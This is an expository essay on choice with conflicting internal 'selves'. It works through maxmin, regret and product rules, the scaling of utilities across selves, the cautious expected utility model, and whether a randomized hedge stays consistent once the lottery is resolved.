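With more than a few options, testing mixtures of two at a time takes too long, and it can also give the wrong answer. Suppose there are three selves and three options, and each option gives 1 to a different self and 0 to the other two. A mixture of any two options leaves one self with nothing and so scores 0, the same as each option alone. Choosing each of the three options with probability 1/3 gives every self 1/3 and so scores 1/3, but testing only pairs would miss this mixture.

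The general problem is a linear program, which means maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Let u_i(j) be self i's utility from option j, and let p_j be the probability of choosing it. The agent chooses the probabilities and one further number, v, to

maximize v
subject to Σ_j p_j u_i(j) ≥ v for every self i,
Σ_j p_j = 1, and p_j ≥ 0 for every option j.

The constraints keep v from exceeding any self's expected utility, so the largest v they allow is the lowest of those expected utilities, which is the maxmin value. Loseto and Lucia point out that ordinary calculus does not help with rules of this kind, because the score has a kink wherever the worst-off self changes. The linear program avoids this difficulty by treating v as one more unknown. For the menu with the uneven compromise, the two selves' constraints are 9a + 2b + 4c ≥ v and a + 6b + 5c ≥ v, where a, b and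 c are the probabilities of the three jobs. The solution is a = 1/9, b = 0 and c = 8/9.

### An adversary who picks the self

Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, uses the same program to find the safest strategy in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. The job choice can be read as such a game between the agent and an imagined adversary. The agent picks an option, the adversary picks the self that will judge it, and the agent receives that self's utility. The agent tries to maximize this utility, while the adversary tries to minimize it. The adversary may know the agent's probabilities but not how the lottery will turn out.

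If neither player can randomize, the order of play matters. When the agent goes first, it picks B, the adversary picks self 1, and the payment is 2. When the adversary goes first, it picks self 2, the agent picks B, and the payment is 6. If both can randomize, the adversary picks self 1 with probability w and self 2 otherwise, so it expects to pay 1 + 8w if the agent chooses A and 6 − 4w if the agent chooses B. The agent will choose the option with the larger expected payment, so the adversary does best to make the two equal by setting w = 5/12. It then expects to pay 13/3 either way. The agent can guarantee the same amount by going first with its best mixture, so the order of play no longer matters.

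John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this always happens when both players have finitely many choices. His minimax theorem says that

max over p of min over w of Σ_i w_i E_i(p) = min over w of max over j of Σ_i w_i u_i(j),

where E_i(p) is self i's expected utility from the mixture p, and the weights w_i are the adversary's probabilities for the selves. One half of the theorem is easy. For any weights, a mixture's maxmin value is at most the weighted average of the selves' expected utilities, which in turn is at most the weighted utility of the best single option. Every set of weights therefore puts a ceiling on what any mixture can score. The harder half is that some set of weights brings the ceiling all the way down to what the agent can achieve. Von Stengel derives it from the duality theorem of linear programming, under which the agent's program and the adversary's have the same optimal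 value.

(The two subjects grew up together. When George Dantzig explained his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, he got a lecture on duality in return, and von Neumann conjectured that duality and his minimax theorem were equivalent. Von Stengel shows that the standard proof in the other direction, from minimax to duality, which Dantzig published in 1951, has a gap, and he repairs it.)

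*The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* recounts how Abraham Wald adapted von Neumann's idea to decisions under uncertainty, with Nature as the adversary. Nobody in either setting has to believe that an adversary exists. The adversary is a way to calculate what to do for an agent that has decided to be cautious.

The adversary's best probabilities, called the supporting weights, can be used to check any proposed answer. In the job example, they are 5/12 for self 1 and 7/12 for self 2. Moving from B to A raises self 1's utility by seven points and lowers self 2's by five. With these weights, the gain and loss cancel, so A and B have the same weighted utility, 13/3, as does every mixture of them. If some mixture gave both selves more than 13/3, its weighted utility would also be more than 13/3, which is impossible. So the mixture with 1/3 on A, which gives both selves exactly 13/3, is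 the best.

They also give a test for new options. A third job that gives (x, y) can improve on the best mixture of A and B exactly when 5x + 7y is more than 52. The even compromise, (4, 4), fails with a total of 48, while the uneven one, (4, 5), passes with 55.

The weights depend on the menu, so they don't measure how much the agent cares about each self. When (4, 5) becomes available, the supporting weights change to 4/9 and 5/9, though the agent's values do not change. And a self that is above the minimum under every best mixture gets no weight, however important it may be to her.

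The weights also help to show that, with n selves, some best mixture uses at most n options. Suppose a best mixture uses more than n. Each of its options must have weighted utility equal to the maxmin value, v, since an option that fell short would bring the mixture's weighted utility, and hence some self's expected utility, below v. Some nonzero shift of probability among these options leaves every self's expected utility unchanged, because there is one equation for each self and one unknown for each option, and so more unknowns than equations. The shift leaves weighted utility unchanged too, and since every option involved has the same weighted utility, the increases and decreases in probability must cancel out. (This step needs v to be different from zero, which the agent can arrange by adding the same constant to all utilities.) So the agent can continue the shift until some option's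 probability reaches zero, drop that option, and repeat until at most n are left.

With two selves, a lottery over two options is therefore always enough, however long the menu. Loseto and Lucia prove this for a wider class of cautious rules. They use the result as a test, since a person with two selves should never pay anything for the right to spread a lottery over more than two options. A person with three selves might, as the example with three options shows.

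### How much caution does it take?

An agent that ranks the jobs by weighted utility, with weights of exactly 5/12 and 7/12, finds A, B and every mixture of them equally good, so it gains nothing from a lottery. The cautious agent instead values each option at its lowest utility, which is 10/3 below the weighted average for A and 7/3 below it for B. The best mixture isn't marked down at all, because both selves give it the same utility. Its gain of 7/3 over B therefore comes entirely from the agent's caution, since the two have the same weighted average.

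Loseto and Lucia show that players with two selves can also strictly prefer to randomize in games against other players. In a standard Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, and a player who randomizes is indifferent between the actions she randomizes over. Loseto and Lucia study a coordination game in which the players get 3 and 1 if both choose one action, 1 and 3 if both choose the other, and nothing if they choose differently. Each player has two selves with different attitudes to risk. Nine of the game's eleven equilibria involve randomizing, but both players strictly prefer to randomize in only one of them.

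An agent that gives its selves fixed weights never wants a lottery. It picks A if self 1's weight is above 5/12 and B if it is below 5/12.

The alpha-maxmin rule lies between extreme caution and extreme optimism, putting weight α on the expected utility of the worst-off self and 1 − α on that of the best-off self. Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Unanimity of two selves in decision making*, derive a version of the rule for uncertain beliefs. Their agent has one utility function and prefers one act to another only if a pessimistic self, which considers the worst case, and an optimistic self, which considers the best, both rank it higher. When the two selves disagree, α determines the choice. They would disagree about the jobs, since B has the better worst case (2 against 1) and A has the better best case (9 against 6).

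Under alpha-maxmin, A scores 9 − 8α and B scores 6 − 4α. The mixture with 1/3 on A scores 13/3 for every α, because it gives the best-off and worst-off selves the same expected utility.

| α | A | B | A with probability 1/3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7 | 5 | 4.33 | A |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 4.33 | A |
| 7/12 | 4.33 | 3.67 | 4.33 | A or the mixture |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 4.33 | The mixture |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.33 | The mixture |

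The agent picks A when α is below 7/12 and mixes when α is above it. As α passes 7/12, the probability of A drops straight from 1 to 1/3 and stays there. Above 7/12, a more cautious agent gains more from the lottery but chooses the same odds. When α is between 7/12 and 3/4, the agent would pick A over B if it had to choose outright, but with a lottery available it chooses A with probability only 1/3.

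With two selves, the alpha-maxmin score is the average of their expected utilities minus (α − 1/2) times the gap between them. At α = 1/2 the gap doesn't matter, and the agent simply averages. Below 1/2 the agent prefers a larger gap, so it has no use for a hedge. Slightly above 1/2 it still picks A, which has the higher average, 5 against 13/3 for the best mixture. Moving from A to the mixture lowers the average by 2/3 and removes a gap of 8, so it raises the score only if 8(α − 1/2) is more than 2/3, which again gives a threshold of 7/12. This is also self 2's supporting weight, because self 2 is the worse-off self everywhere between A and the best mixture. Alpha-maxmin therefore acts there like a weighted average with α on self 2, and A ties with the mixture when α is 7/12.

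An agent can be cautious in other ways, and these don't all favour a lottery in the same cases. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) considers a planner who must choose between two actions without knowing the true state of the world, and finds that the case for splitting between them depends on the decision criterion. One such criterion, minimax regret, can also be applied to selves. A self's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of what its favourite option would have given it, and the agent chooses the mixture whose largest regret is smallest. Under this rule, mixing two options is justified whenever the selves disagree about which is better, because choosing either one outright leaves some self with a regret that a small chance of the other would reduce. When A gives (9, 5) and B gives (8, 7), an agent that minimizes regret takes A with probability 1/3,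 while an agent that follows maxmin takes B with certainty.

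## How can the selves' utilities be put on one scale?

The answer in the job example depends heavily on the assumption that the two selves' utilities are on one scale. A self's ranking of lotteries determines its utility function only up to the choice of a zero and a unit. If u represents the ranking, so does a + bu, for any number a and any positive number b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The choice of zero and unit makes no difference to the unanimity rule, but the maxmin rule depends on which self is worst off, and so on whether 2 for self 1 is less than 6 for self 2.

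Job A gave (9, 1) and job B gave (2, 6), and the best mixture took A with probability 1/3. If we double self 1's utilities, it still ranks every lottery as before, but A now gives (18, 1) and B gives (4, 6). With probability t of A, the expected utilities are 4 + 14t and 6 − 5t, which are equal at t = 2/19. The person now takes A, the well-paid job, about one time in ten instead of one time in three, though nothing about her or the jobs has changed. If we triple self 1's utilities instead, B gives (6, 6). Any chance of A would then lower self 2's expected utility below 6, so she takes B for certain.

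More generally, multiplying self 1's utilities by s makes the best probability of A equal to (6 − 2s)/(5 + 7s), as long as s is between 1/9 and 3. Over that range the probability falls from 1 to 0, so we can get any answer we like by choosing the unit. We can do the same by moving the zero. Adding 2 to self 1's utilities halves the probability of A to 1/6, and adding 4 brings it down to 0. (It may seem odd that larger numbers for the self that cares about pay make the well-paid job less likely. Under maxmin, larger numbers mean that a self is better off, and so has less claim on the lottery.)

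Maxmin's choice can depend on both the zero and the unit of each self's utility function. If an agent instead adds up its selves' utilities, only the units matter. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* points out that moving one function's zero adds the same amount to every option's sum, which leaves the ranking unchanged, but changing its unit can alter the ranking.

The problem is easy to see in Ong and Qiu's model of the ultimatum game. The constant k, which they call a "level parameter", is the fairness self's utility when the players' payoffs are equal. It sets the zero point of that self's utility scale, and the self's preferences don't determine its value. For an offer of 4 euros, with the sensitivity to inequality γ at 1, the best acceptance probability is k/16 for k up to 16. So k = 10 gives the earlier answer of 0.625, k = 5 gives about 0.31, and the receiver always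 accepts if k is 16 or more.

Ong and Qiu note that k = 10 turns the fairness self's utility into a well-known formula by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which a person's utility is her own money minus a penalty for inequality. The two formulas match only when the shares add up to 20, so the match doesn't fully justify choosing 10 as a way to measure both selves' utilities in euros. After a rejection both players have nothing, and Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives 0, not 10. If we use 0, rejecting is worth the same to both selves and the receiver never gains by mixing. The direction of one prediction is the same for any positive k. When γ is above one half, the receiver accepts better offers more often, up to the point where she always accepts.

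Putting the selves' utilities on one scale is easier for someone who only wants to describe behaviour. In the theorems of Maccheroni and Cerreia-Vioglio, the agent already has a complete ranking of lotteries, and the common scale is derived from that ranking. If a person reliably prefers odds of one in three to all other odds, an observer learns something about how her selves' utilities compare. But an agent who is still trying to complete her preferences can't derive the scale this way, because she doesn't yet have the ranking.

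### Scoring each self from 0 to 1

A simple repair is to score each self's favourite option on the menu 1 and its least favourite 0, with everything else in proportion. Job A then scores (1, 0) and job B scores (0, 1), so the best mixture is a fair coin. The same is true of any two options on which two selves disagree. She would still toss a fair coin if job A paid one dollar a year more and job B left her twenty more free hours a week.

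When there are only two options, a rule that ignores the zero and unit of each self's utility function can't tell a mild conflict from a severe one. We can turn any expected-utility function that favours A into any other that favours A by changing its zero and unit, so the rule can use only which option each self prefers. If it also treats the selves alike, it has to recommend even odds in every conflict.

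With a third option, the rule can partly reflect strength of preference, because the gap between A and B can be measured against other gaps on the same self's scale. But then options nobody would choose can also affect the answer. Suppose job D gives (2, 0), which both selves consider worse than A. Self 1's scores don't change, since D is no worse for it than B. Self 2's worst result drops from 1 to 0, so its score for A rises from 0 to 1/6. The two selves' expected scores are t and 1 − 5t/6, and the best probability of A rises from 1/2 to 6/11.

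A worse job has a larger effect. If D gives (2, −94), perhaps because the hours are unbearable, the best probability of A is 20/21. D stretches self 2's scale so much that the difference between A and B becomes very small on it. As a result, self 2 nearly always loses out because of a job she was never going to take.

The selves' utilities can also be scaled by their variance or by the distance from their average to their best result. Both methods have been proposed for similar problems. Economists compare utility across people, and philosophers who are unsure which moral theory is right compare what is at stake according to each. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* treats these as formally the same problem and argues that giving every function the same variance is the most plausible way to give each person or theory an equal say. *Intertheoretic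 utility comparison* favours using the distance between the average and the best result, on the ground that an agent's job is to move the outcome from random to best. The worst result has no comparable role, which counts against scoring the worst result 0 and the best 1.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes this second method, which rescales each function to fix its maximum and mean. With the mean taken over the menu, the best mixture of the two jobs is again a fair coin. Adding D = (2, 0) moves the probability of A to 11/21, or about 0.52. Setting each self's mean to zero and equalizing variances also gives even odds for the two jobs and about 0.52 after D is added. These methods are therefore less sensitive to D, but adding it still changes the probabilities.

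In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson raises a further objection to rules that avoid comparisons, including variance normalization. Such rules can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the agent gives any credence to. For example, an agent with two selves chooses between (10, 0) and (0, 1) on Monday and between (1, 0) and (0, 10) on Tuesday, and each self's utilities add up over the two days. Tossing a fair coin each day gives each self 5.5 on average. Taking the first option on Monday and the second on Tuesday gives each self 10. The agent only needs to compare each self's own stakes across the two days to see that this is better.

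(This isn't purely a fault of normalization. Plain maxmin on the scale given does even worse if the agent takes each day separately, since each self then ends up with about 1.8.)

### Smallest regrets and largest products

If she minimizes the largest regret, the zero point of each self's utility scale doesn't matter. Each self's regret is measured from its own favourite option, so adding a constant to all its utilities leaves its regrets unchanged. Job A gives self 1 a regret of 0 and self 2 a regret of 5, while job B gives them regrets of 7 and 0. If she takes A with probability t, the regrets are 7(1 − t) and 5t. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at t = 7/12.

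Minimax regret is equivalent to setting each self's favourite option to zero and then applying maxmin. This doesn't fix the unit of each self's scale. Doubling self 1's utilities also doubles its regrets, so the best probability of A rises to 14/19, whereas under maxmin the same change lowered it from 1/3 to 2/19. Self 1's larger numbers count as larger losses under minimax regret but as greater well-being under maxmin, so the agent can't know which way an error in the scale will shift her choice until she has picked a rule.

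With regret, too, an option the agent never takes can change the best mix. Job D has no effect because it isn't any self's favourite. But suppose we add a job E that gives (12, −20). The agent never takes it, but it becomes self 1's favourite, so self 1's regrets under A and B rise to 3 and 10. The best probability of A then rises from 7/12 to 5/6.

(Regret here is a matter of arithmetic, not of feeling. Ong and Qiu argue that their receiver has no regret to avoid, because accepting and rejecting both have certain results, and people regret a choice only when some option was risky and theirs turned out worse. A self can fall short of its favourite option with no risk anywhere.)

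To get rid of the unit as well, the agent can multiply. John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should maximize the product of their gains over what each would get if the talks failed. Two selves have no talks that could fail, so we might measure each self's gain from its worst result on the menu. For the two jobs, the product is

7t × 5(1 − t) = 35t(1 − t),

which is largest at t = 1/2. Adding a constant to a self's utilities leaves its gains unchanged, and doubling its utilities doubles the product for every t, so neither affects the best choice. But even odds are again the answer to every conflict between two selves over two options, and D moves the answer again. With D on the menu, self 2's gain is 6 − 5t and the product is largest at t = 3/5.

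The table shows the best probability of job A under each rule.

| Rule | Original utilities | Self 1 doubled | 2 added to self 1 | D = (2, 0) on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin on the given scale | 1/3 | 2/19 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Maxmin on scores from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 6/11 |
| Smallest largest regret | 7/12 | 14/19 | 7/12 | 7/12 |
| Largest product of gains | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

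The product rule looks better if the agent has a natural fallback. If turning down both offers would leave her in a job worth (0, 0), she can measure gains from there. The product is then (2 + 7t)(6 − 5t), which is largest at t = 16/35, and D makes no difference. The worker with a blank form and a bonus to divide has no fallback. We could invent one for her, or score the best outcome she can imagine as 1 and the worst as 0 for both selves, but then we would be making the comparison between selves that these rules were meant to avoid.

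Maximizing a product is the same as maximizing a sum of logarithms. The product rule is therefore one of the less extreme kinds of caution, like maximizing the sum of the square roots of the selves' expected utilities. But unlike the square-root rule, the product rule doesn't depend on the unit used for each self's utility, because doubling a self's gains adds the same constant to the logarithm of its gain from every option.

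Qiu (2019), in *Completing incomplete preferences*, develops a general rule of this kind, in which the agent applies a concave function to each self's expected utility and takes a weighted average. To put the utilities on a common scale, he assumes that the agent has complete preferences over sure payments of money, so that every self gives a payment the same utility. In his example, option x is worth 1 to one self and 0 to the other, and a sure payment is worth y to both. The selves have equal weight, and the concave function is 1 − e^(−u). When y is between about 0.27 and 0.5, the agent does best by taking x with probability ln((1 − y)/y) and the payment otherwise. At y = 0.38, x and the payment each score about 0.316, while the best mixture takes x with probability 0.49 and scores about 0.336.

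Qiu's assumption suits conflicts over things like delay or free time, but not conflicts over risk. If all the selves agreed on the utility of every sure sum of money, they would have the same utility function for money and could never disagree about a monetary lottery.

### Counting in money

Selves that disagree about risk can still be put on one scale if the conversion into money comes last. In the cautious expected utility model, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues published in 2015, each self first works out its own expected utility for a lottery over sums of money. The agent then asks what sure sum that self would find exactly as good, which is the self's certainty equivalent, and values the lottery at the lowest of these sums. If W is the set of the selves' utility functions, all continuous and strictly increasing in money, the value of lottery p is

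V(p) = inf over v in W of c(p, v), where c(p, v) = v⁻¹(Σ p(z)v(z)).

With finitely many selves, the infimum is the minimum. Replacing v by a + bv changes the expected utility of the lottery and the utility of every sure sum in the same way, so the certainty equivalent does not change. The agent can therefore choose any zero and unit for each self's utility without affecting the result.

Suppose a person with two selves must choose between two gambles. Self 1 cares mostly about the first 50 dollars, perhaps because a bill is due, so its utility has a slope of 1 up to 50 dollars and 0.2 above that. Self 2 dreads ending up with almost nothing, so its utility has a slope of 4 up to 10 dollars and 1 above that. Gamble P pays 100 or 20 dollars with equal probability. Gamble Q pays 50 dollars with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing.

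For self 1, 100 dollars has a utility of 60 and 20 dollars has a utility of 20. P's expected utility is therefore 40, the utility of a sure 40 dollars. For self 2, the utilities are 130 and 50, which average 90, the utility of a sure 60 dollars. Q's expected utility is 45 for self 1, the utility of a sure 45 dollars, and 72 for self 2, the utility of a sure 42 dollars.

| Gamble | Self 1 | Self 2 | Value |
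|---|---|---|---|
| P | $40 | $60 | $40 |
| Q | $45 | $42 | $42 |
| P with probability 3/23, otherwise Q | $44.35 | $44.35 | $44.35 |

If the agent takes P with probability t and Q otherwise, self 1's certainty equivalent is 45 − 5t dollars and self 2's is 42 + 18t dollars. These are equal at t = 3/23, where the mixture is worth about $44.35 to each self. So she hedges, and the value of hedging is a sum of money instead of a number on an arbitrary scale.

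If the agent had applied maxmin to the raw utilities, it would instead have taken Q for certain. P gives (40, 90) and Q gives (45, 72), so self 1 is worse off than self 2 under both gambles, and Q gives self 1 more. If we halve self 2's utilities, the agent takes P with probability 9/14, even though the certainty equivalents haven't changed.

(They change in straight lines here because each self's slope is constant over the range where they fall. Usually they curve, and the agent can't find the best mixture with a single linear program. She can instead name a target sum, use a linear program to check whether some mixture gives every self at least the utility of that sum, and then raise or lower the target.)

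The agent can gain from hedging only if its selves are cautious about different things, such as a shortfall below 50 dollars and a shortfall below 10. If one self has utility √x and another has x^0.8, the first is more risk-averse at every level of wealth and always has the lower certainty equivalent for a gamble, so the agent maximizes that self's expected utility and has no reason to hedge.

### Negative certainty independence

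Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the model from an agent's complete ranking of monetary lotteries. They assume that the ranking is transitive and continuous and that more money for sure is better than less. The only other axiom is negative certainty independence, which Dillenberger introduced in 2010. It requires that, for all lotteries p and q, every sure sum x and every probability λ,

if p is at least as good as x for sure, then λp + (1 − λ)q is at least as good as λx + (1 − λ)q,

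where λx stands for a chance λ of getting x. Full independence would also require the reverse, that a sure sum better than p remains better after both are mixed with q. The weaker axiom allows a sure sum to lose some of its appeal when it stops being sure. It doesn't allow a sure sum to gain appeal that way.

The model satisfies the axiom. If p's value is at least x, then every self's certainty equivalent for p is at least x, so every self finds p at least as good as x for sure. Because each self maximizes expected utility, each also finds the mixture containing p at least as good as the mixture containing x. The lowest certainty equivalent for the first mixture therefore can't be below the lowest for the second. If p's value is less than x, at least one self prefers x for sure, but the others may not, and a different self may determine the value of the mixtures.

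Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove the harder converse using the comparisons that hold under every possible mixing, which follow a unanimity rule for some set of selves. By the axiom, whenever the agent finds p at least as good as a sure sum, every self agrees, so the agent's certainty equivalent for p can't exceed any self's. It also can't be lower than all of them by some margin. If it were, every self would prefer p to some sure sum slightly above the agent's certainty equivalent, and the agent would have to agree, which is a contradiction.

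The model explains the Allais paradox, in which people prefer the sure 3,000 to the chance of 4,000 but switch when both prizes become unlikely. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that two selves are enough to produce this switch. One has the utility function −e^(−0.0002x) and the other x^0.8, and their certainty equivalents are as follows.

| Prospect | Exponential self | Power self | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
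| 3,000 for sure | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

The exponential self prefers the prospect of 3,000 in both choices, and the power self prefers the prospect of 4,000 in both. The agent switches because the exponential self gives the lower value to the 80% gamble, while the power self gives the lower value to both low-probability gambles. Taking the lower value does not affect the sure 3,000, because all selves value it at 3,000.

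With the same pair of selves, the paradox should disappear when the stakes are small. For prizes below 1,000, the power self is the more risk-averse of the two, so it determines every value and the agent maximizes expected utility. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite several experiments in which the paradox occurred less often with small stakes than with large ones. Models that distort probabilities according to the rank of the prizes can't explain this, because changing the stakes doesn't change the ranks.

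Other evidence is mixed. In an experiment by John Conlisk, about half of the subjects violated expected utility when one option was certain and about 32% when none was, as we would expect from the model. But Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also mention two studies that found the opposite of the certainty effect, which the axiom forbids, and they wrote in 2015 that they knew of no comprehensive test of the axiom. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) traces two more patterns to the same combination of caution and uncertainty about which utility function to use. One is loss aversion, and the other is the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) shows that an agent with finitely many selves strictly wants to randomize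 as a hedge in some choices if and only if it is biased towards certainty in some choices.

### When in doubt, take the cash

Another result in the 2015 paper matters more for an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose the agent prefers more money to less, and its incomplete ranking of monetary lotteries satisfies independence and continuity. It wants to complete the ranking so that it takes a sure sum over a lottery unless all the selves behind the ranking consider the lottery at least as good. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that exactly one completion does this, and that it values each lottery at the lowest certainty equivalent among those selves.

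This argument for maxmin under conflicting tastes parallels the one Gilboa and colleagues gave for uncertain beliefs. The selves may still assign different utilities to a sure 50 dollars, but the agent compares only their certainty equivalents, the sure sums that each self considers as good as a given lottery. For a sure 50 dollars, every self's certainty equivalent is 50 dollars.

This also limits when randomizing can help in the model. Mixing two sure sums never helps, since every self prefers the larger one. Mixing a sure sum with a lottery never helps either. If some self prefers the sure sum to the lottery, that self also prefers it to any mixture of the two, so the mixture is worth less than the sum. If no self prefers the sure sum, every self finds the lottery at least as good as any mixture. In the examples of the worker and the receiver, each option has a certain result, and the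 selves disagree about what that result is worth. If we describe the receiver's options only by how much money she gets, she accepts any positive offer.

To apply the rule to them, we would need to replace money with some other good that every self wants more of. An even split of a variable sum would not work for the worker. Her fairness self gives every even split a utility of 100, whether it is 5 dollars each or 500, so no even split matches the 20 that it gives to the 90/10 split. Money fails in the same way for the self that cares only about free time, since no sum is equivalent to an afternoon off.

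Even when every self wants the good used as the unit, the choice of that good can decide the result. Suppose an employee can have either a bonus of 1,000 dollars or five extra days off. One of her selves values a day off at 50 dollars and the other at 400 dollars. If she counts in dollars, the bonus is worth 1,000 to both selves, and the days off are worth 250 to one and 2,000 to the other. The bonus has the higher minimum, 1,000 compared with 250, so she takes the bonus. If she counts in days, the days off are worth five to both selves, and the bonus is worth 20 to one and 2.5 to the other. The days off have the higher minimum, 5 compared with 2.5, so she takes the days off.

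Neither calculation compares one self's utilities with the other's, and neither depends on the choice of a zero or a unit. But each favours the option that consists of the good she measures value in. For gambles over money, the obvious measure is money. For a choice between money and time, she would first have to decide which of them to use as the standard, and that is very close to the question her selves disagree about.

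## Does the mixture keep its value once the coin has landed?

Suppose the person with two job offers has settled on a scale for her selves' utilities. Job A gives (9, 1), job B gives (2, 6), and her best mixture, which takes A with probability 1/3, is worth 13/3. She calculates this by averaging over the lottery for each self and then taking the lower average. She could also reverse the order, taking the lower utility for each job and then averaging over the lottery. A scores 1 and B scores 2, so the same mixture is worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3, which is less than B alone.

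If p_j is the probability of option j and u_i(j) is self i's utility from it, the two values are

averaging first: min over i of Σ_j p_j u_i(j)

worst case first: Σ_j p_j [min over i of u_i(j)].

A mixture can be scored by averaging each self's utility over the options and then taking the worst case, or by taking each option's worst case and then averaging. The first score is never lower than the second, because no self's utility from an option is below that option's worst case. The second score is a weighted average of the options' own scores, so it can't beat the best of them. The case for a hedge therefore depends on averaging first. Maccheroni's axioms lead to that order, but they concern how an agent ranks lotteries at one moment. They don't determine what the agent does once the lottery has produced a result and it can still choose.

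### When the die picks job A

Suppose she decides to roll a die and take job A on a one or a two and job B on anything else. Before the roll, each self has an expected utility of about 4.33. If the roll gives B, self 1's utility drops to 2, and if it gives A, self 2's drops to 1. Either way, the worst-off self has a lower utility than before the roll.

If the roll gives her A, which is worth 1, she switches to B, which is still available and worth 2. If it gives her B, she has no reason to switch to A. She ends up with B either way, so the plan is worth 2, not 13/3. If she foresees this, she knows before rolling that the plan amounts to choosing B.

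She hasn't learned anything about the jobs or about her own values. But before the roll, self 2's poor result under A was balanced by a good chance of getting 6 under B, and that chance is now gone. (If she can roll again, she will want to after either result, since her rule values a fresh roll at 13/3. She would even pay for it, which could get expensive.)

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, trace conflicts like this one to two assumptions. One is consequentialism, which says that the choice at any moment depends only on what can still happen. The other is reduction, which says that the agent values a plan the same as the one-off lottery it would produce. Under reduction, following the die is the best plan, with a value of 13/3, but under consequentialism she drops that plan if the die picks A. An agent who accepts both assumptions and wants to hedge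 here is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that she won't carry out the plan she chose.

What happens next depends on how much the agent foresees and how firmly it keeps to plans. A myopic agent rolls the die intending to follow the result, but then takes B. A sophisticated agent predicts this and takes B straight away. A resolute agent rolls the die and, if it lands on A, takes A as planned.

The temptation to switch disappears when the options tie. In Ong and Qiu's simplest example, accepting and rejecting an unfair offer both score 0. A receiver who has tossed a fair coin has no reason to switch to the other answer, so she keeps her hedge as long as she can't toss again.

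### Making the result stick

The most direct remedy is to remove the later choice, for example by having a friend roll the die and send the acceptance letter. A large enough penalty would also work. Suppose going against the die lowers each self's utility by c. If the die picks A, switching to B gives (2 − c, 6 − c), which scores 2 − c, so she stays with A whenever c is more than 1. She then never incurs the penalty, so the threat doesn't lower either self's utility.

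It takes a much larger penalty to stop her rolling again. Suppose the die has picked B, which leaves self 1 worst off with a utility of 2. If a second roll moved her to A, she would get (9 − c, 1 − c), which self 1 prefers to B if c is less than 7. For any such c, she can improve on B by rolling again with a small enough chance of switching to A.

The arrangement doesn't have to be fully reliable, either. Suppose the friend forgets half the time, in which case she takes B herself. She can compensate by telling the friend to choose A on a roll of one to four. The overall chance of A is then half of 2/3, or 1/3, so the mixture is again worth 13/3. This adjustment works as long as the friend remembers at least one time in three.

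Henderson, Hobson and Zeng (2022), in *Cautious stochastic choice, optimal stopping and deliberate randomization*, explicitly assume that an agent who randomizes sticks to the result. Their agent must decide when to sell an asset whose price fluctuates. It follows the cautious expected utility model, so it values each selling plan at its selves' lowest certainty equivalent. For an agent with a single utility function, it is optimal to fix a lower and an upper price and sell when the asset first reaches either. Henderson and colleagues construct examples in which the cautious agent does strictly better by drawing its pair of prices at random. It could commit to the draw by leaving a standing order with a broker.

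People selling assets in experiments don't seem to commit themselves in this way. Henderson and colleagues cite a study by Philipp Strack and Paul Viefers in which players behaved inconsistently within a round 75% of the time. On average, players had seen a price three times before they sold at it. This is evidence against fixed limits, and Henderson and colleagues consider it consistent with their model. But it is weak evidence for committed randomizing, because someone who drew a selling price at the start and stuck to it would sell the first time the asset reached that price.

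### Does a lost chance still count?

An agent without a binding device could reject consequentialism instead. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues for this with the example of a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son points out that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance.

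On Machina's account, the mother is consistent. She preferred a procedure that gave each child an even chance, and her son's chance was real even though he lost. The risks an agent has already borne can affect what it should do now, just as they affected the value of the whole lottery beforehand.

He also thinks that the usual argument from dynamic inconsistency begs the question. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports his objection that consequentialism is a dynamic form of the "very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject". Separability means that the agent can evaluate one branch of a lottery without looking at the others. The maxmin rule violates it, since a chance of job A is worth more when the rest of the lottery is good for self 2. The argument therefore needs a further reason why an agent that considers the other branches before the roll should ignore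 them afterwards.

Bradley and Stefánsson explain what would be wrong with the second toss. If the mother tosses again only when the coin picks her daughter, her son's overall chance of the treat rises to three quarters and her daughter's falls to one quarter. Similarly, if the person choosing between jobs rolls once more whenever the die picks A, the overall chance of A falls from 1/3 to 1/9. Self 1's expected utility is then 2.78, so the plan is worth less than a single roll. If she always rolls twice and follows the second result, the chance of A stays at 1/3 and she gains nothing.

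This shows that rolling again is a bad plan, but she could still ask why she should care about the plan after the roll. Bradley and Stefánsson answer this for the case of fairness. They imagine a benefactor who can either give a good to one person outright or toss a coin between two others, with a small loss to whichever of them wins. The coin may look better before the toss because it spreads the chances more evenly, but afterwards giving the good to the first person looks better because it avoids the loss. They argue that the two others benefited from having a chance of the good, and that ignoring the coin would take this benefit away. A benefactor who values chances for their own sake therefore still has a reason to follow the coin, and can predict this before the toss.

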